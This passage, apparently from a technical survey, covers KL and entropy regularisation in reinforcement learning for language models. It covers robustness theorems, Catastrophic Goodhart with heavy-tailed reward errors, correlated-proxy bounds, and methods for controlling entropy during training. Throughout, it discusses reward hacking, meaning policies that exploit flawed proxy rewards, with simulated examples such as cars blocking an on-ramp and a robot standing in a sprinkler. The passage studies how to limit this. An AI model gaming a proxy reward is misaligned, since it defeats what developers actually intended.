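$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{e^{\Delta(y)/\alpha}}{\pi(y)} \ \le\ \log\sum_y e^{\Delta(y)/\alpha} \ \le\ 0$$

Rearranging gives $\sum_y \pi(y)\Delta(y) \le -\alpha H(\pi)$, and the adversary reaches this limit by choosing $\Delta(y)=\alpha\log\pi(y)$.

Because of the minus sign, the adversary has to *add* reward. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theorem with two actions that have rewards of 2 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the optimal policy chooses them 73% and 27% of the time. The worst reward function in the set gives a reward of 2.31 for either action, which is more than either original reward. The original rewards are not in the set, since $\Delta = 0$ for both actions gives a sum of 2 and the limit is 1. On those rewards the policy averages 1.73, which is below the "worst case" of 2.31. Eysenbach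 and Levine acknowledge that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on. Reward hacking involves the opposite error, in which an answer is worth less than its proxy reward, so the theorem in this form does not protect against it.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, repair this by proving a parallel result for KL penalties. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the adversary's limit becomes

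$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1$$

and the policy's worst score is its expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The most damaging change is $\Delta(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, so the adversary cuts the reward of answers that training has made more likely and raises the reward of the others.

For an entropy bonus, they recommend the equivalent KL penalty with a uniform reference, which has the same optimal policy but gives a more useful guarantee. With this penalty, the adversary in the two-action example lowers the better action from 2 to 1.62 and raises the worse one from 1 to 1.62. The policy is guaranteed at least 1.62 on every reward function in the set, including the original. At the optimum, the adversary always removes each action's advantage, measured against the regularised value of the situation, so the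 policy has no reason to prefer one action to another. A stronger penalty enlarges the set of errors covered but lowers the guaranteed score.

### Whether real errors fall inside the set

The adversary can lower the reward of some answers only by raising the reward of others, and large reductions count exponentially more towards the limit than small ones. Real proxy errors do not have to balance like this. For example, a reward model can overrate padded summaries without underrating anything else. If its only errors are overratings, every $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is at least 1 and some are greater, so their average exceeds 1 and the error lies outside the set.

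The theorem can still give a weaker guarantee for such errors. If the average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ under the reference policy is finite, subtracting a constant from $\Delta$ brings the error back inside the set, and the guarantee falls by the same constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R-\Delta] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]$$

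In the 100-answer example, the exploit has a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true value of 0. With an entropy bonus of 0.1, the last term is 1.04 and the inequality guarantees the honest answer a probability of 0.07%, though its actual probability is 0.7%. With a KL penalty of the same strength and a reference policy that gives the exploit once in a million, the last term is 0.145 and the guaranteed probability is 79%. The error is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the reference policy.

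Eysenbach and Levine also tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. Both ordinary and entropy-regularised training did well on the original reward, but only entropy-regularised training did well on the worst-case reward, $r-\log\pi$. This is weak evidence about real reward errors, because the average of $r-\log\pi$ is the expected reward plus the entropy, which is what entropy-regularised training maximises.

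The evidence is better for changes in the environment. A second theorem shows that entropy-regularised training maximises a lower bound on performance when an adversary alters how the world responds to actions, provided the training uses a pessimistic version of the reward. In simulation, an entropy-regularised robot arm learned many routes for pushing a puck to its goal, and often got around an obstacle absent in training. An ordinary policy learned one route and almost always hit the obstacle. In a peg-insertion task, only the entropy-regularised policy succeeded when the worst-placed hole was 1.5 or 2 cm from its original position. The researchers found that this robustness needs a fairly large entropy coefficient.

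Knowing many routes helps when something blocks one of them. It could also help with a wrong reward if the error affects only some of the good answers. It helps much less when the proxy ranks a bad answer above all the good ones, as in the 100-answer example.

An appendix to *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of possible rewards, some reward function exists for which entropy-regularised training produces the policy with the best worst-case performance. The proof sets that reward function to the logarithm of that policy, so a developer would already need to know the policy to write the reward.

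### Errors with light and heavy tails

The weaker guarantee fails completely if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$ is infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can happen then. It writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. The outcome depends on the *tail* of $X$, the probability that an answer from the reference policy has an error above some large number $t$. A tail is *light* if it eventually shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a normal distribution. It is *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, as it does for financial returns.

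"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves in Theorem 1 that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are distributions with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Theorem 3 extends this result to policies that write text. The construction barely changes the reference policy, slightly raising the probability of extremely high rewards.

Suppose that the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and take $t$ to be one million. The reference policy produces such an error once in $10^{12}$ answers. A new policy produces one with probability $10/t$, or once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference. Each of these errors is worth at least a million, so they raise the average reward by at least 10. The KL divergence is approximately

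$$\frac{10}{t}\log\frac{10/t}{1/t^2} - \frac{10}{t} = 10^{-5}\,(\ln 10^7 - 1) \approx 0.00015 \text{ nats}$$

If the tail were exponential, $e^{-t}$, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Raising the average by 10 would require at least 7.6 nats, however it was done. With the heavy tail, a larger $t$ gives the same gain with even less divergence, and no penalty coefficient is high enough to prevent it. The penalised objective then has no maximum, and the formula for the optimal policy no longer applies because its constant $Z$ is infinite.

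Theorem 2 shows that if the true value $V$ has a light tail, a small KL divergence permits only a small change in its average. The new policy therefore has an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name slightly overstates the result, which is a failure to improve. The policy in the example behaves like its reference 99.999% of the time.

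The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think it is more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would keep growing, which could leave room for real improvement. Such policies would be hard to reach in practice, because policy gradient can reinforce only answers that the policy samples, and a run would probably never sample an error that occurs once in $10^{12}$ answers. Training could still reach that error gradually if milder versions of it are common enough to be sampled.

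Theorem 4 gives conditions under which more optimisation keeps helping, even with a flawed proxy. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Independence means that knowing how good an answer is reveals nothing about how wrong its score is. This seems unlikely for a learned reward model. The summariser's reward model overrated length, for example, and padding affects quality as well as score. Theorems 1 to 3 don't need independence, but Theorem 4 does. Kwa and colleagues found that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make Theorem 4 false. In their counterexample, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. When the errors vary more than quality does, the highest scores mostly go to mediocre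 answers with large positive errors, and true value stops rising.

Earlier experiments by Gao and others found over-optimisation in small reward models, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. Light tails would have prevented over-optimisation if error had been independent of quality, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the two were probably dependent.

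### Testing the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of uniformly random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, while another test was consistent with a light tail.

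They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Keeping only the top one in about 600,000 of Llama's ordinary answers would produce the same divergence. This exploit therefore added very little reward for its KL divergence, unlike the exploits in Theorem 1, which need little divergence.

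These results are reassuring about the two models tested but are weaker evidence about reward models in general. The tests measured the whole reward, not the error, although it would be unusual for a light-tailed reward to have a heavy-tailed error. Tens of thousands of samples give little information about events rarer than one in a million. The search covered only a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The reward over a finite set of texts has a maximum, so it can't strictly have a heavy tail, but a reward that follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to a very large maximum causes the same problem.

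The ambiguous result is the relevant one for an entropy bonus, because the bonus's reference policy picks tokens uniformly at random. Theorem 1 also applies to that reference policy. If rewards for random text were heavy-tailed, a policy could earn a very large reward with entropy only 0.00015 nats below the maximum, so near-maximum entropy would be no evidence against exploitation of the proxy.

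### Capped divergence and bounded rewards

Some developers set a target for the KL divergence and adjust $\beta$ during training to stay near it, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Kwa and colleagues warn that with heavy-tailed errors this probably leaves true value close to its starting level. They support this with a plausible argument, not a theorem. In their argument, a policy can change the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks raise the reward but also increase the KL divergence, so the policy must reduce the divergence elsewhere to stay near the target. Once most of the reward comes from hacks, giving up some quality reduces the reward less than hacking less often would, so the policy gives up quality.

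Bounding the reward can help only if the bound applies to each answer separately. If no single answer can score above 10, for example, a one-in-100,000 hack adds at most a few ten-thousandths to the average, and Theorem 1 no longer applies. Squashing the *average* reward into a fixed range makes the problem worse, because the policy can then get almost all of the available reward from rare, extreme hacks, and the KL penalty is lower if it otherwise stays close to the reference.

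Per-answer bounds also have a cost when true value itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped profits, which would have no reason to care about the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Clipping changes in score to between −1 and 1 is standard for agents that learn Atari games, where the exact score is not the real goal anyway. (How developers use reward caps in practice is a separate matter.)

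### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people choose proxies. A designer of traffic software might reward high average speed because, with ordinary drivers, faster traffic means shorter journeys. In a simulator, self-driving cars optimised for that proxy blocked a motorway on-ramp, so that traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

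Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a *base policy*, which has the same role as the reference policy. They define *reward hacking* as optimising the proxy in a way that produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is more precise than the usual one but narrower, because it excludes policies that exploit the proxy but still achieve higher true reward than the base policy.

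The definition leads to a lower bound on true reward. Let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where both gains are relative to the base policy, and $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence* of the new policy from it. For a single prompt, this is

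$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part with variance $1-r^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much a policy can gain from the leftover part, given the policy's chi-squared divergence. This suggests training on the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

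The bound is tight for the rare exploit. Under the reference policy, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.999996. For the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$, the bound guarantees the honest answer a probability of at least 99.85%, and the actual probability is 99.97%. At $\beta = 0.03$, where the policy mostly chooses the exploit, the guaranteed and actual probabilities are both 2.8%. The bound is this tight because the proxy is wrong about only one answer. If the reference policy were uniform over the 100 answers, as it implicitly is with an entropy bonus, the correlation would be only 0.55.

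Hacking also raises chi-squared divergence far more than KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.03$, the exploit is about 970,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio and is about 13, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself and is about 945,000. Chi-squared divergence also blocks the low-penalty strategy in the heavy-tailed example, because moving probability $10/t$ onto errors with tail $1/t^2$ gives a divergence of about 100, however large $t$ is. This protection is limited, because with an even heavier tail, such as $1/t^{1.5}$, the divergence again falls towards zero as $t$ grows.

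Using the bound requires knowing $r$. A developer can estimate it by having trusted judges score samples from the base policy, but the samples are likely to miss rare errors. Ten thousand samples would almost certainly not include the one-in-a-million exploit. The estimated correlation would then be 1, the recommended penalty would be zero, and the bound would imply that any rise in the proxy was a real improvement.

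The bound can also be too conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every $r$ between 0 and 1 there are problems where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. In these problems, someone relying on the bound would have no proof that leaving the base policy was safe.

### Penalising where a policy ends up

For policies that take many actions in a row, Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence between *occupancy measures*, where an occupancy measure is the distribution of situations a policy gets into, together with the actions it takes there. The usual KL penalty compares only the choice of action in each situation, and small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

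One proof shows that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward across all problems, however a developer scales it. For a chatbot that writes one answer, the whole answer counts as a single action, so this kind of penalty coincides with one based on the states and actions the model visits. The two differ once a model uses tools or holds a long conversation.

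Occupancy measures are harder to work with because nobody can calculate them directly for a large problem. The team trained a second network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the divergence. They then compared penalties in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed.
- In pandemic policy, it left out the political cost of some decisions.
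- In glucose control, it gave priority to saving money on insulin.
- In RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward.
- In a toy grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes also earned reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

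| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty led to collapse, and every penalty in the table prevented it. The evidence for penalising occupancy measures rather than actions is strongest in glucose control, where the action penalty did no better than the base policy and the occupancy penalty came close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. The evidence for chi-squared over KL divergence is weaker. In glucose control, the KL penalty on occupancy measures scored −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared, and the best pandemic result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on situations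 alone. In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27).

All these scores use the best coefficient for each method, which the team chose using the true reward. A developer who has only the proxy cannot do that and must guess the coefficient. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties also tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, so the guess can be less accurate.

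## Controlling entropy during a training run

Entropy is easier to tune than a divergence penalty because developers can measure it at every training step without knowing the true reward. Choosing a target value is harder. In practice, a developer measures entropy, works out why it is falling, chooses a control, sets its strength, and checks whether the model still performs well.

### Measuring entropy

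Training software usually reports the average entropy per token:

$$\bar H = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part already written. The average entropy is low even before reinforcement learning, because most tokens have only one or two sensible options. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, started at about 0.37 nats, and ordinary GRPO training reduced this to 0.018.

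Even an average entropy of 0.018 nats per token leaves room for variety. An answer's total entropy is the sum over its tokens, so a 1,000-token answer at that level has 18 nats, as much as a uniform choice among about 66 million answers. Most of those may be rewordings of one solution, so a developer can't tell from the average how many methods the model still uses.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the total by whether an answer passes the check. If a share $p$ of answers pass, then

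$$H(Y) = h(p) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{pass}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{fail})$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the pass/fail outcome itself. Suppose that half the answers pass, that passing answers have an entropy of 10 nats, and that failing ones have 30. The total is 20.7. If training raises the pass rate to 90% and changes nothing else, the total falls to 12.3, although the passing answers are as varied as before.

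The numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic. At all 12 endpoints that Yu and colleagues compared, failing answers had higher entropy per token than passing ones. A developer should therefore log the two groups separately. A pass means only that the proxy accepted the answer, so successful exploits count as passes.

### Why entropy falls

A language model gives each possible next token $a$ a number $z_a$, its *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, $\pi(a) = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, use this to predict how one training step changes entropy. If the step changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$, the probabilities change by

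$$\Delta\pi(a) \approx \pi(a)\big(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z}\big)$$

where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average logit change, weighted by probability. The probability changes add up to zero, so the change in $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ is approximately $-\sum_a \Delta\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. Putting the first expression into the second gives the covariance rule:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

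A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when training raises the logits of likely tokens and rises when it raises the logits of unlikely ones. An exact policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $A(a)$ is the token's advantage. In natural policy gradient, a variant that measures step size by how much the probabilities change, each logit changes by $\eta A(a)$.

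A policy that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats. If the common token earns a reward of 1 and the rare one earns 0, their advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The policy-gradient step changes their logits by $+0.09\eta$ and $-0.09\eta$, the covariance between log-probability and logit change is $0.036\eta$, and entropy falls. If the rare token earns the reward instead, the covariance has the same size but the opposite sign, and entropy rises. Larger changes follow the same pattern. Raising the common token's probability to 0.95 lowers entropy to 0.199 nats, and raising the rare token's probability to 0.2 increases it to 0.500 nats.

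The rule suggests that learning a reward hack can raise entropy at first, because a rare exploit with a high score is an unlikely choice with a high advantage. This is an inference that Cui and colleagues did not test. If the exploit's probability grows from 10% to 90%, entropy rises until the probability reaches 50%, then falls back to where it started. Rising entropy could therefore be a sign of either useful exploration or the early stage of a hack.

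The approximation works well in real training. Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six algorithms. Excluding failed training, the rule correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout a run, which explains the steady decline in entropy. The covariance was largest on easy prompts, where the model's most likely answer is usually right.

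Entropy tends to drift down even when the rewards contain no information. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that under certain conditions sampling noise alone lowers entropy on average. Suppose a policy is split 50/50 between two tokens, and noise moves it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. Each token's average probability is unchanged, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. As a remedy, they propose a KL penalty that applies only to the distribution among correct answers.

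The training schedule also affects entropy. When Jin and colleagues made one, two or four updates on each batch of answers, final entropy was 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018, respectively. Less varied training problems also led to lower entropy.

### The entropy–performance curve

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, the figures were 94% and 93%.

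Within each run, performance $R$ closely followed a curve with two fitted constants:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

When entropy falls to zero ($H = 0$), performance reaches a ceiling of $b - a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the final score with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding. Changing the training algorithm did not change the curve. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains performance by losing entropy, and that further training improves performance little once the entropy is gone.

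The curve is useful for forecasting but is weaker evidence of causation. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues also say the relationship may not be universal, since other models and training data have produced different patterns.

Jin and colleagues tested more directly whether performance still improves when entropy is held up, using an adjustable bonus to keep it near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO alone. Performance can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

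GTPO, one of the six algorithms that Yu and colleagues tested, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. Across all six algorithms, the models' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy.

Petrenko and colleagues offer a way to reconcile some of these results. In their experiments, runs with more total entropy from start to finish had higher test accuracy, while differences in entropy that appeared only in the last few steps had little effect. This makes sense if variety helps mainly while the policy is still finding new solutions. However, the evidence is a correlation across runs, many of which also differed in their algorithm.

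These studies do not measure reward hacking. Cui and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers "to avoid reward hacking", and the others used similar tasks. Higher accuracy on these tasks is evidence that exploration helped. Testing whether entropy control reduces reward hacking would require experiments with a flawed proxy reward.

### Why a fixed bonus is hard to set

The simplest control adds an entropy bonus $\alpha \bar H$ to the training objective and keeps $\alpha$ fixed. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other baselines. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment in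 which the policy became uniformly random at an entropy coefficient of 0.05.

Part of the problem is that the bonus pulls the model towards a uniform choice over the whole vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B has 152,064 tokens, but Hu and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than five have a probability above one in a million at any position. They prove that the logarithmic factors in the entropy gradient add up to a very large number over all the unlikely tokens. That sum overstates the pressure on these tokens, because a softmax model also multiplies each factor by the token's probability. A token with a probability of one in a billion therefore barely moves at first.

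Long answers make the problem worse. The model gets one reward for the whole answer, but the bonus applies at every token, and each stray token affects everything written after it. If 0.1% of tokens are stray, an 8,000-token answer has only a 0.03% chance of avoiding them all. Once stray tokens ruin every answer in a GRPO group, all the scores are equal and all the advantages are zero. Nothing then opposes the bonus, which is a likely reason why entropy explodes so suddenly.

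*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* proves a bound that includes both length and vocabulary. Once training has nearly converged, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most a small optimisation error plus

$$\alpha\, T \log\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{|\mathcal{A}^*|^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is the maximum length, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the size of the vocabulary, and $|\mathcal{A}^*|$ the number of optimal answers. With one optimal answer, $T = 3{,}072$, Qwen's vocabulary and $\alpha = 0.002$, this term is 73, although a pass/fail reward never exceeds 1. For a game with six moves and 100 turns, it is 0.36. The bound is a worst case, so 73 does not mean that training will fail, but it gives no assurance that training will succeed. In an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, and did not help when five or fewer were.

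Hu and colleagues propose moving the variety from individual tokens to whole answers. Their method, Info-GRPO, adds a random "seed" number to the prompt for half of each group. Training then adds

$$\lambda\big[\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid x)) - H(\pi(\cdot\mid x,z))\big]$$

where $z$ is the seed, $\lambda = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The model learns to be confident once it has a seed, and to stay mildly varied without one. Average accuracy rose from 41.2% to 41.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.0% to 49.1% on its mathematics version.

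### Adjusting the bonus to a target

A developer can also fix the desired entropy and let the coefficient change. *Soft actor-critic*, a common algorithm for robot control, maximises reward subject to a minimum average entropy $H_0$. It enforces the minimum through a coefficient called the *temperature*, which in simplified form follows

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \alpha + \eta\,(H_0 - H)\big)$$

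The temperature rises when entropy is too low and falls when it is too high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that entropy is part of the main objective here, not just a helper term. In *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025) warn that the changing temperature can make training unstable. Their alternative rescales the logits during updates to guarantee a minimum entropy under certain assumptions. They report improvements of 9.0% and 37.4% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, with less than 7% extra computation.

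For language models, Jin and colleagues used a simpler rule from earlier work. The rule raises the coefficient by a fixed step whenever entropy is below a floor $\delta$ and lowers it by the same step otherwise. The bonus applies only below the floor. *PAEC* (2026) describes a similar penalty that applies only to selected positions in the answer. In its experiments, entropy settled at a moderate level with no loss in validation performance.

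AEnt, the method in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, combines its restriction to higher-ranked tokens with an adjustable coefficient. It rescales those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, and keeps the resulting *clamped entropy* $\tilde H$ between a floor and a ceiling:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \beta\max(H_{\text{low}}-\tilde H, 0) - \beta\max(\tilde H - H_{\text{high}}, 0)$$

In one experiment, the entropy floor was 0.15, the ceiling was 0.24, and $\alpha$ stayed between 0.0006 and 0.009. Over six mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 45.0%, a fixed entropy bonus 45.2% and AEnt 46.8%. With a different model and dataset, GRPO averaged 61.6%, the fixed bonus 62.5% and AEnt 64.4%.

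It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the clamping. In the first experiment, AEnt left out only the bottom third of tokens. If that means a third of the vocabulary, as the definition implies, about 100,000 tokens remain, and the logarithm of the vocabulary size falls only from 11.9 to 11.5. The adjustable coefficient had a clearer effect. Accuracy was similar with a constant coefficient, but entropy grew out of control and the model wrote long, repetitive answers.

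REPO, one of two methods from Petrenko and colleagues, puts the bonus into the advantage:

$$A_{\text{REPO}}(a) = A(a) - \beta\, L(a), \qquad L(a) = \log\pi(a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(a')\big]$$

An unlikely token has a negative $L$, so REPO raises its advantage. REPO-R, the version tested most, sets $\beta$ to $\zeta|A(a)|$. With $\zeta = 0.05$, an unlikely token with $L = -5$ and an advantage of 1 gets an adjusted advantage of 1.25. If the token's advantage is −1, the adjusted value is −0.75, so REPO penalises unlikely mistakes less.

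A controller sets $\zeta$. It records the entropy of the first batch, then doubles $\zeta$ after each batch with lower entropy than the first and halves it after each batch with higher entropy. When $\zeta$ becomes very small, the controller flips the sign of $\zeta$ so that REPO can also reduce entropy. The calculation needs only the probabilities of sampled tokens, whereas an exact entropy bonus needs the logits of the entire vocabulary. Petrenko and colleagues show that another version, REPO-D, is equivalent to an entropy bonus. Its practical advantages are therefore the controller and an estimate that takes less computation, and it still pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution.

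### Changing the clipping thresholds

PPO and GRPO, which builds on it, usually make several updates with each batch of answers. To keep the policy from moving too far, they compute the ratio of each sampled token's new probability to its old one, and *clip* the update when the ratio leaves the range from $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. The upper limit stops updates from further raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage, and the lower limit stops them from further reducing the probability of one with a negative advantage.

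The upper clipping limit lowers entropy because it holds back unlikely tokens. With $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping stops it. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never affects it. The lower limit raises entropy by protecting unlikely tokens from further suppression.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive these effects for simplified versions of the training step. They also consider random rewards, which remove the ordinary reward contribution, so that only clipping changes entropy. The result depends on trained language models putting most of their probability on a few tokens, and it does not hold for every distribution.

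A developer can raise entropy by increasing $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ or decreasing $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, increases $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28 and keeps $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2. When Jin and colleagues made that change alone, final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.539. It rose to 0.047 when they instead decreased $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.12, and fell to 0.016 when they increased $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.28. Average mathematics accuracy fell in all three cases, by 1.0, 2.8 and 1.1 percentage points respectively.

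Fixed thresholds do not hold entropy at any particular level, and Petrenko and colleagues saw it rise uncontrollably in some DAPO runs. Their second method, ADAPO, starts with DAPO's thresholds and adjusts the upper one, $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. It multiplies $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ by 1.05 when entropy is below its starting value and by 0.95 when entropy is above it, always keeping the threshold between 0.2 and 0.32.

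They also prove that a batch can reduce entropy by at most a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ if every ratio stays within the limits. The guarantee is weak over a long run because, with $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$, ten batches could remove 89% of the entropy.

Rounding errors can undo a careful choice of thresholds. Many training systems store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with low precision. Random rounding errors in a logarithm make the ratio too large on average, because the exponential function amplifies positive errors more than negative ones. The upper limit then takes effect too early and the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy. After Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, a DAPO run that had lost entropy gained it instead.

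### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, a very small number of tokens had extreme covariance values. Cui and colleagues calculate a value for each of the $N$ tokens in a batch:

$$C_i = \big(\log\pi(y_i) - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Two methods act only on the extremes:

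- **Clip-Cov** finds tokens with $C_i$ between 1 and 5, randomly selects a number of them equal to 0.02% of the batch, and gives them no gradient.
- **KL-Cov** takes the tokens with the highest values (the top 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion one) and penalises changes from the policy that generated the batch. The penalty has a weight of 1.

Clip-Cov ignores only 200 tokens in a batch of a million. It probably works mostly by no longer suppressing unlikely tokens in failed answers, although people often describe the ignored tokens as likely ones with high advantages. If the average log-probability is −0.4, even a certain token is only 0.4 above average. The largest GRPO advantage in a group of eight answers is about 2.6, so a likely token's covariance can barely reach the threshold of 1, whereas an unlikely token with a negative advantage reaches it easily.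 Consistent with this explanation, Yu and colleagues found that extreme positive covariances made up more of the total in failed answers.

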